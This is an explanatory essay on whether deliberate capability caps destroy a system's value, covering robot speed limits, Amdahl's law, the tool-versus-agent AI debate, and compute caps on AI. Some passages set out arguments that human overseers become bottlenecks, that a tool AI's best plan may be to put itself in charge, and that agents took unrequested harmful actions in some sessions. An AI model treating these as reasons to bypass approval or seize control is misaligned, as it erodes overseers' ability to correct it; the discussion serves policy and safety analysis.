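# Does deliberately capping a system's capability destroy most of its value?

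## What a capability cap is and how its cost is measured

A capability cap is a deliberate limit that keeps a system from doing everything it technically could. Designers and regulators have capped factory robots, trucks, stock exchanges, consumer devices and, more recently, AI models, usually to make them safer or fairer. Critics argue that a capped system loses most of its value, while defenders argue that a well-placed cap leaves it mostly as useful as before.

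A soldering robot on an electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea, is a small example of a capability cap. It inserts three cables into each motor and solders them, with no fence around it, while a worker walks up every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take finished motors away. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when a sensor detects someone just beyond the edge of the table, and stops when someone reaches into the working area. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on production time by recording the production of ten motors with workers present and replaying the data under different rules. Slowing and stopping added about 9% to production time, while a cruder rule, stopping the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table, added 23%. The figures are rough, since they come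 from a simulation on ten motors by employees of the robot's maker, but one limit added more than twice as much time as another with the same purpose.

Nine percent is far from most of the robot's value, but is that result typical? If deliberately capping a system's capability destroys most of its value only in some cases, what distinguishes those cases?

### Caps, checks and limits that bind

A cap reduces a system's value only when the user would otherwise exceed it. The speed limit on the Pohang robot slows it only while someone is close by. A limiter set at 110 km/h delays a courier on the motorway every day but has no effect on a van that never leaves town.

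Caps also differ in how firmly they hold. Nobody can override a hard limit in use, such as a truck limiter that cuts the fuel at a set speed. A soft limit, such as a dashboard chime, warns or resists but lets the user go on. Because the driver can override it, a soft limit interferes less when there is a good reason to go faster, but it also gives weaker protection when the reason is bad.

A safety check blocks a particular action because that action would turn out badly, and it lets everything else through. A cap also restricts harmless actions. For example, the Pohang robot slows down for workers it would never have touched. A perfect check would block nothing that anyone wanted, but real checks misfire, and each false alarm restricts a harmless action, as a cap would. In one experiment in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot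 that halted at every touch took 21 seconds to finish a task that took 6.3 seconds under two less strict rules.

### The share of value lost

A simple estimate of what a cap costs multiplies two numbers:

share of value lost ≈ share of tasks in which the cap binds × average loss in each of those tasks

If a cap limits a system on a fifth of its tasks and halves the value of each of those tasks, it removes about a tenth of the total value.

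Economists use the same multiplication to estimate gains. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) calculates AI's economy-wide benefit from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving per task. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that links a productivity change in one part of an economy to the change in the whole. The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. The working-paper version put the productivity gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same kind of formula with a much larger effect per task and got about 19.9% (0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, where the last factor is labour's share of costs). Estimates of the value lost to a cap also depend heavily on the two inputs, so the sources of those inputs matter.

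The easiest mistake to make with the first number is to count tasks. Suppose an assistant does a hundred tasks a month and a cap rules out five of them. The loss is 5% by count, but 60% by value if those five tasks bring in 60% of the assistant's earnings. The formula therefore weights each task by its share of total value, *w*. If *d* is the fraction of that value the cap removes (zero where the cap does not bind), the share lost is the sum of *w* × *d* over all tasks.

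Weighting tasks by price is better than counting them, but it can also be badly wrong. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, Elliott and Jackson (2025) consider a 5% fall in the productivity of the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, once buyers and sellers have adjusted, the economy loses about $25 billion, as the share-of-value formula predicts. In the short run, nobody can find other suppliers, so a 5% shortage of chips holds up 5% of all the goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much. Elliott and Jackson also quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined colleagues arguing that because electricity is only 4% of the economy, losing 80% of it would shrink the economy by no more than about 3%.

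The value of a task therefore includes the value of whatever depends on it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain of tasks in which damage to one link can be very costly. Jones is writing about sabotage, but the same reasoning applies to a cap that removes a single step nobody else can supply. Timing also matters, because a sudden cap on a running process resembles the chip shortage, whereas a cap that everybody knew about from the start gives them time to build around it.

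### What slowing a machine does to the time a task takes

Caps on speed allow a more exact calculation, because few tasks consist entirely of the motion that the cap slows. Let the original task take one unit of time, and let *f* be the fraction of it spent on that motion. The remainder, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. If the cap makes the motion *s* times slower, that part now takes *f* × *s*. Adding the two gives

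relative task time = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

If *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 4, the unaffected part of the task takes 0.6 of the original total time and the slowed part takes 1.6, so the whole task takes 2.2 times as long as before. The machine therefore does 1/2.2, or about 45%, of its former work per hour, compared with 25% if the whole task were four times slower. *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays* (2019) defines productivity as this ratio, the uninterrupted task time divided by the task time with people around. The factor of four is pessimistic, because Electronics360's trade article *What is force limiting in cobots?* (2026) gives it as the most by which robots built to work beside people lag behind ordinary industrial robots.

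The value of 0.4 for *f* is realistic for simple handling work. In *Critically fast pick-and-place with suction cups* (2018), the robot spent 1.95 seconds of an average 4.29-second cycle moving, 2 seconds waiting for the suction pump and the rest planning its path, so *f* was about 0.45. Slowing the motion fourfold would lengthen the cycle to about 10.1 seconds, or 2.4 times the original. A long sweep with no waiting would have an *f* near 1 and would take almost four times as long.

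The formula holds only if the cap binds throughout the motion. If it binds for only a fraction *p* of the motion, because people are nearby only part of the time, the relative task time falls to 1 + *p* × *f* × (*s* − 1). With *p* at a quarter, the relative task time in the example falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

The same arithmetic, run in the other direction, is Amdahl's law, which gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. The argument behind it comes from Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If a fraction *q* of the time speeds up by a factor *k*, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*k*). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely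 fast, the program would run only four times faster, because the other quarter of the work would remain.

The law applies directly to machines that must wait for a person's approval. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the software becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The approval requirement also sacrifices more speed as the software improves. When the person and the software each take half the time, removing the person would double the speed. Once the software is ten times faster, its part takes 0.05 of the original total time instead of 0.5, while the person's still takes 0.5, so removing the person would make the process eleven times faster.

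### What to compare the capped system with

Any claim about lost value needs a baseline, which may be the same system without the cap, the next best alternative, or no system at all. For the Pohang robot, the choice of baseline determines whether the result is a loss or a gain.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The same robot with no slowing or stopping | about 9% more production time |
| An experienced worker doing the same soldering | 159 seconds per motor against 141, before any safety slowdowns |
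| The production stage before the robot arrived | estimated output up 81–99% |
| The whole production line before the robot arrived | estimated output up about 5% |

Although the robot is slower than the person it replaced, the stage's estimated output nearly doubles. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the jobs running in parallel. One operator used to treat the circuit boards, solder the cables and test the motors in sequence, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With a robot soldering, the three jobs run at the same time. The whole line gains only 5% because this stage is a small part of the roughly 3,200 seconds of work in each motor, as Amdahl's law predicts.

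How large a loss looks also depends on the baseline. If *U* is the uncapped output, *C* the capped output and *A* the output of the next best alternative, the cap removes (*U* − *C*)/*U* of the output but (*U* − *C*)/(*U* − *A*) of the *gain* from having the system. Lengthening the robot's 159 seconds by 9%, to about 173 seconds, loses 8% of the stage's output and about a sixth of the improvement over the old 319-second routine. If the old routine had taken 170 seconds, the same slowdown would have eliminated the improvement. A small cap can therefore destroy all of a system's value when the alternative is nearly as good, while a severe cap can leave most of it when the alternative is poor.

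The uncapped machine is sometimes an unfair standard. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) timed a robot arm at full speed for reference, but noted that running it that way beside a person would break the safety standard. A full-speed robot needs a fence or other barrier, which has its own costs. According to IEEE's *Collaborative robots*, collaborative robots give up peak speed and payload to work near people, so the economic case for them depends on how quickly a factory can install them and switch them to new work.

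### Whose value counts

Private value is what the user gets. A more powerful leaf blower lets a homeowner finish the lawn sooner, and a limit on the motor removes that benefit. Social value also includes the effects on everyone else. A noise limit for leaf blowers slows the gardening but makes the street quieter, so it may leave the owner worse off and still make people better off overall.

Positional value comes only from being ahead of others. In a noisy restaurant, if one table lowers its voice, its guests can no longer hear one another, but if every table does so, everyone hears as well as before. A cap on one competitor can therefore destroy value that the same cap on all competitors would leave untouched. Part of the slow trading firm's handicap in Branwen's example is positional, because some of a fast trade's value comes from getting there before someone else. Some exchanges delay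 all orders equally for this reason.

### Workarounds

Users rarely accept a cap passively. A workaround is any way of regaining what the cap removed, and the main kinds are these:

- Redesigning the equipment so that the limit allows more. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a robot with a soft skin wired to its emergency stop could safely move at 0.45 m/s in a situation for which the formula in the safety standard allows 0.13 m/s.
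- Rearranging the task so that the cap binds less often. Svarny and colleagues got their best results by letting the arm run at full speed until a person came close.
- Switching to a supplier, country or product without the cap.
- Disabling the cap, by tampering with the device or its software.
- Adding the missing ability from outside. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* describes writing programs that answer a question and then, once they do so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible.

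The soft skin and the rearranged task recover value while keeping people safe. Tampering recovers value by removing the protection, so a cap that most users disable may seem to sacrifice little value only because it no longer limits the system. Switching supplier moves both the value and the risk to the new supplier.

### Tool AI, agent AI and bounded AI

The administrator's comment was part of a 2012 debate about whether to limit AI to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, for neglecting that option. In Karnofsky's account, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result for a person to use or discard, as Google Maps does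 with a route, while an agent carries the action out. Tool AI therefore advises or computes while people decide and act, and agent AI carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions by itself.

Bounded AI is AI whose autonomy, generality, power or permitted subjects somebody has deliberately limited. Tool AI is one kind, in which autonomy is limited. A model that can discuss almost anything but refuses to help with dangerous biology is also bounded, because its permitted subjects are limited.

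These limits enter the share-of-value formula in different ways. A ban on a subject typically affects few tasks but removes nearly all the value of each, while a rule that a person must approve every step affects a great many tasks and removes part of the value of each. Under Amdahl's law, the size of that part depends on how long the person takes. In an invented example, a ban that affects 2% of a model's value and removes all of it reduces the model's value by 2%. An approval rule that affects 60% of the value and removes half of it reduces the total by 30%, and that loss grows as the model gets faster.

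## The view that a cap destroys most of the value

Karnofsky (2012) proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that even an AI far more intelligent than people could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and other factors, then lets the driver choose. It has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. Karnofsky thought this design would also work for more powerful AI because most software calculates the best option before acting on it, so programmers can have it display the option instead. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky wrote that an advanced AI of this kind "could be extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

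In his reply, Gwern Branwen traces the idea to 2011, when Karnofsky discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute. Branwen dates the essay that developed the idea to May 2013, but the essay is older, since it includes an update from September 2012.

The proposal left room for autonomy to grow. If a tool needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why, and people could drop particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. To the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to outrun rivals, Karnofsky replied that a programmer that reckless would probably ignore safety theory as well, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky was much more worried about AI. He recalled guessing that the tool-agent distinction might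 explain why experts seemed unconcerned, and abandoning that guess after getting to know the field. He had changed his mind about the risk, which left open how useful a tool would be.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a tool would be much less useful than an agent. Branwen expects agents to get more done, and to become more intelligent because a system that can choose its own actions learns and reasons better.

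### Users want outcomes

Branwen argues that people ask for advice because they cannot get the result directly. A driver wants to reach the destination without driving. An investor wants the profit, and cannot use an excellent tip that expires within microseconds.

The two examples differ in how much the tool leaves for the user to do. No person can act on the stock tip in time, so a cap that allows only advice removes all of its value. The driver still arrives, and the map prevents wrong turns. A self-driving car would also spare the driver from driving, which may be worth a lot to a commuter but very little to someone who enjoys driving. People choosing a school or a medical treatment may want to make the decision themselves. Branwen is right that acting usually adds value, but the amount depends on how much work remains after the advice and how quickly the advice becomes outdated.

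### The person becomes the bottleneck

In Branwen's trading example, a firm that keeps a human overseer gives up more speed as the software improves, by Amdahl's law, so it may eventually prefer an AI that is worse in other respects but can run alone. Branwen argues that no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in its decision loop and remain profitable. That explains why firms remove the overseer. But Branwen also mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software ran up ruinous losses in 2012 before the staff could stop it, and those losses belong in any estimate of what removing the overseer is worth.

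People also make mistakes, and Branwen's main example is chess. In 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program during the game (Ciancarini and Pareschi, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, 2026). At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level picked among moves suggested by several programs. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

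Tournament results show less clearly when that change came. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams consistently took first place in eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the programs could already beat the best people. Those tournaments ended before an unaided program had overtaken the best teams.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult programs, provides later evidence. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12, three points ahead of the field, when players relied on printed sources. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player, so no one won a game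 through better judgement. But the draws do not show that people made the play worse, because two very strong programs might also draw almost every game.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated chess teams to examine why a weaker partner stops helping. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team's score was its share of the available points over 1,000 games against another chess program, with a draw counting as half a win. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35, but a team whose manager had learned when to choose each partner's move scored 0.54. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, no team with a realistic manager beat Leela alone. A team with an idealised manager, which could look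 ahead to see how each choice would turn out, still beat Leela alone. This means that Maia still suggested some useful moves, but the realistic managers could not reliably pick them out.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which Gwern Branwen said that the era of useful human-machine chess teams had "lasted barely a decade". A reader objected that chess, unlike most human work, has fixed options and hides no information. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured such teams.

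Experiments in other fields support Branwen on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, partly depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that combinations outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better partner, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

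*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a medical experiment in which physicians without AI had a median score of 74% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Putting a physician in charge lowered the score by 16 points, which is about a sixth of what GPT-4 scored alone but almost nine-tenths of the 18-point gain it could have brought over unaided physicians. By the second measure, the human step destroyed most of the value, though this is a single test and treating patients involves much more than diagnosis.

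Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person who oversees a much stronger machine an "asymmetric error channel" because the person has few chances to improve a choice and many to spoil it. They limit the claim to individual decisions. In chess, as skill at the board came to matter less, skill at selecting, configuring and tuning programs came to matter more. A cap that requires approval of every move can therefore waste human effort that would be valuable elsewhere.

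### An agent can do whatever a tool can

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are never worse. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match the tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. In symbols, if *T* is the set of behaviours open to a tool and *A* the larger set open to an agent, then

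best value in *A* ≥ best value in *T*

because the best option in a set cannot get worse when the set grows. Branwen attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and its time horizon must be long enough for the benefits of experimenting to repay the costs.

The inequality compares the best that each system could do, whereas users get the system that training actually produced, including its errors. When a tool recommends something harmful, a person has a chance to stop it, but an agent's mistake takes effect at once. Let *g* be the value gained per task by letting the AI act, *e* the number of additional harmful errors per task, and *L* the average cost of such an error. Acting is worthwhile only if

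*g* > *e* × *L*

Suppose an agent saves five minutes per task and causes one additional harmful error in every thousand tasks. It saves time overall as long as the average error wastes less than 5,000 minutes of work, or about 83 hours. A mangled spreadsheet wastes far less than that, but a deleted customer database could waste more. If the person introduces more errors than they catch, *e* is negative, and the approval step both takes time and adds errors.

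Branwen's prediction that users will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse" allows for this kind of exception. An agent that almost never errs may still be considerably worse where a single error can be catastrophic.

The proof also assumes that people will allow the agent everywhere they allow the tool. As Svarny and colleagues noted, a factory is not allowed to run a robot arm at full speed beside a worker, so an uncapped arm produces nothing there unless the factory fences it off. The factory needs assurance that the arm *will* slow down, not just that it can, and a hard limit can provide it. In such a setting, the cap creates value that the uncapped arm could not deliver.

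### Choosing actions also improves learning

A longer part of Branwen's essay is about intelligence. Branwen counts many things as actions: concentrating on one part of an input, spending longer on a hard problem, selecting training examples, adjusting a neural network's design, and experimenting in the world. Each can make a system more accurate or cheaper to train.

A program that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a program must find an alloy's melting point somewhere within a range of 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the sample melted at a given temperature. If somebody picks the temperatures at random, the program needs on the order of 1,000 tests to get within about a degree. If the program picks them, it can halve the remaining range with each test and needs about ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of *ε*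 falls from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*). Branwen cites this result for a toy problem, and the reduction may be smaller in real problems.

A tool could achieve the same saving by showing the next temperature to test, much as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. A person can easily run ten tests, but learning to grip objects with a robot arm may take far too many attempts for anyone to approve one by one.

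Most of the actions on Branwen's list happen inside a computer, during training or while the system works out an answer. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. It didn't need to act in the outside world to improve, and the finished program could show its moves to a human player. A rule that the finished product may only advise would not have prevented this gain, but a ban on learning through trial and error would have. Branwen's argument about intelligence therefore applies mainly to caps on how developers train an AI, and to tasks that a system can learn only by acting in the real world.

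Two of Branwen's own examples blur the boundary between tools and agents. Google tests changes to its map program on its users and benefits when they use it more, so a product that only displays routes, which Branwen calls a "secret agent", may still learn from the consequences of its advice. GPT-3, an early language model, was trained only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents well. These examples suggest that a product that only displays answers can gain some of the benefits of acting, and that training without actions can produce more capable systems than expected. The unclear boundary also makes the cap harder to enforce.

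### Competition makes restraint unstable

If agents get more done and learn faster, their users will outcompete the users of tools. Branwen argues that somebody will always prefer an agent, and that rivals must then follow or fall behind. Branwen's military example is the American drone programme. The Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and by 2019 the Pentagon had begun to retreat in its papers from earlier assurances that the military would never use fully autonomous drones.

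*Tools want to become agents* uses a thought experiment to describe how a cap could fail even without a rival. It points out that the AI itself is often the most capable resource its owner has, so if the owner asks it for the best plan to reach some goal, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. Commenters replied that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would simply stop, but it could still propose such a plan before stopping. One commenter raised the more ordinary concern that people might gradually make a tool more of an agent because each step seemed like a good idea at the time.

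Competition can make a cap unstable even if the cap removes very little value. A firm with thin profit margins may abandon a limit that reduces its output by 2%, so the collapse of a cap is weak evidence that the cap destroyed most of the value. Some of the loss also comes from falling behind rivals, and a trading firm avoids that part if its exchange slows everybody equally. Rival armies have no higher authority to impose a common delay, so restraint is much harder to sustain. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

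### From answering to acting

AI companies have since moved in the direction Branwen predicted, especially in software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Adoption in other fields was much slower. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study from early 2026 that described a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

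The same study found that experienced users let Claude Code act without approving individual steps more often than new users, who did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the longest unsupervised runs exceeded 40 minutes, and that experienced users interrupted more often when something looked wrong. They had moved from approving every step to watching for problems, much as Karnofsky had proposed for data collection.

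In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, auto mode has a second AI system check each one and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with evidence that users had been approving requests out of habit. They accepted 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

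The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. However, real sessions showed the same pattern. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In the earlier formula, *e* appears to have been negative, and the human step reduced both speed and safety.

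Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of proposed code changes. If auto mode were the only difference, requiring manual approval would cut output by a fifth (1/1.25 = 80%). The true loss could be smaller, because teams that chose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with. It could also be larger, because many users of manual approval had already found workarounds and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so the approval rule often did not limit work.

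Auto mode is itself a cap. It never allows certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Blocking a small number of actions lets users leave the agent working for hours on everything else. Users still review the larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of the requests for individual actions, and Anthropic advises them to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

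## The view that most of the value survives a well-placed cap

Auto mode blocks a few kinds of action and lets an agent do the rest. Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar limit for AI as a whole in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argues that people can have almost everything they want from AI without building machines that could replace them.

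### Three traits and where they meet

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three traits. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, as the language model GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does at predicting protein shapes. Aguirre considers systems with all three traits the most dangerous, because they could pursue their aims in any field and outperform the people trying to stop them.

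He calls everything short of that point "Tool AI". The term is wider than Karnofsky's, since it includes cars and bidding programs that act by themselves, and it corresponds roughly to bounded AI. The essay's appendix proposes stricter rules as the traits accumulate:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three traits | nothing | nothing |
| Strong in one | nothing | depends on risk and use |
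| Strong in two | registration | an approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case guaranteeing that the risk is bounded, plus a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computation limit | prohibited | prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below a set level. The rules do not ban the combination of all three traits, but Aguirre doubts that anyone can yet supply the guarantee, so for now the approval requirement would work much like a ban. Developers of such systems would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault. Weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt from this stricter liability, which would give companies a reason to build them instead.

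The combination that this cap would rule out also creates much of the value. Aguirre himself writes that it is what makes humans so effective, and that companies are racing for a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. A cap that denied them that share would be very costly to them. Society would lose less, because part of the money would go to workers instead, but the loss would still be substantial if automation would have made goods much cheaper.

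The size of the loss also depends on when the cap takes effect. In March 2025, the appendix classed GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. The coding agents of 2026 work unsupervised for long stretches, on many subjects and often at an expert's level, so they would probably be classed as having all three traits. In 2025 the cap would mainly have prevented future products, but now it would apply to products people use every day.

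### How much computation the proposal allows

Regulators would find it hard to measure the three traits, so Aguirre adds two limits on computation, which they can count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications). No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster of chips working at that maximum speed would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

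The training count includes more than the final training run. If a developer trains a huge model and uses its answers to teach a small one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the huge one. That computation is excluded only if a person has significantly changed the answers before they are used to train the small model. This rule prevents developers from staying under the limit by distilling a model that exceeds it.

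When Aguirre wrote, no model had reached the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the limit. It also estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run doubles in about five months (log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years). Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the largest models of 2026 have probably passed the limit, although their developers rarely publish the figures.

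Existing hardware can also reach the speed limit. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Aguirre's rough conversion. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000, and at full theoretical speed it could use up the training allowance in about 17 days. How often the speed limit would bind depends on how regulators measure speed. Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model. Taken literally, that would restrict a popular model for serving many customers at once, which is no more dangerous than serving a few.

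Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, then in three years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what takes about 1.6 × 10²⁸ today (2.5³ ≈ 15.6), and regulators would have to cut the limit to about 6 × 10²⁵ to hold capability steady. Aguirre accepts that in this case the limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and his plan lets an international agency lower it.

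Computation is an imprecise measure of ability, even at a given moment. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A limit on computation can therefore block a large, harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one. For this reason, Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter category even if it were narrow and passive.

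These would be hard limits, enforced partly by the chips. A regulator could license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would keep clusters small. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

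Developers could escape a national limit by moving abroad, so the plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. The United States would pause first and could resume if other countries refused to follow. A shared limit would also address the part of Branwen's competition argument that rests on positional value.

### Why the loss might be small

Aguirre writes that if we forgo superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit.

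One reason is that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, who guessed that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth if developers kept refining them without making them bigger. The "deployment overhang" that Anthropic reported in early 2026 is consistent with this. But unused ability has more than one cause. If a company isn't using a model because its staff haven't learned how, a cap does little harm while they catch up. But the company may instead be holding off because one answer in twenty is wrong, and a cap could then prevent the better model it is waiting for. Webb's estimate doesn't separate these two causes or compare the growth he describes with growth under uncapped AI.

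Narrow systems provide a stronger argument, because some already far outperform people while using little computation. AlphaFold, for example, is highly valuable and far below the proposed limits. Developers could also split the computation allowance, as Aguirre suggests, spending half on general training and half on a few specialities. The resulting system would have superhuman skill in those specialities and roughly human ability elsewhere.

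However, protein folding has a well-defined answer and many solved examples, and much valuable work has neither. Aguirre gives driving as a counterexample in a footnote. It looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems do it reasonably well, but making them safe enough for the road takes extensive knowledge of the world, such as knowing that a child may follow a ball into the street. The final gain in reliability can require much of the generality that the cap is meant to limit, and in safety-critical work a system may be worth little without that gain.

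Aguirre also argues that human experts with good tools can replace artificial experts. To improve nuclear physics, he writes, nobody needs an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones exist and would gladly use better tools. This works best where experts are plentiful and mostly need faster calculation, and less well where they are scarce, because a tool can help each specialist do more but cannot add specialists. Patients with a rare disease that has only a dozen specialists worldwide would benefit far more from an artificial expert that anyone could copy than from better tools for those specialists. Adding a human expert also does not always improve on the tool's results, as the diagnostic test with GPT-4 showed.

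Even so, Amdahl's law limits how much time replacing the expert can save. A drug might take ten years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. If good tools cut the other three years to one, the drug would arrive after eight years. If an artificial expert cut them to nothing, it would still take seven. The cap would then delay the drug by one year, unless the artificial expert could also shorten the trials.

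### Slower medicine and the option of waiting

Aguirre concedes that curing diseases will take longer without more powerful AI, and calls this "a real cost". He argues for accepting it because medical advances would be of little use if AI caused a war or the collapse of society, and because building more powerful systems too early might be irreversible, while a civilisation that waits can still build them once it knows how to do so safely.

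Economists call the second reason option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that building now brings a benefit *V* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *q*. Suppose also that waiting reveals which outcome to expect, so that people build only if it is safe, but that the delay wastes a fraction *d* of the benefit. Then

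value of building now = (1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *L*

value of waiting = (1 − *q*) × *V* × (1 − *d*)

Waiting is better if *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *V* × *d*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe, *L* is how bad it would be, *V* is the value of success, and *d* is the fraction of that value lost to delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, waiting is better as long as the catastrophe would be more than 1.9 times as bad as success would be good. Anyone who thinks that AI could end human civilisation will easily accept that the catastrophe would be that bad.

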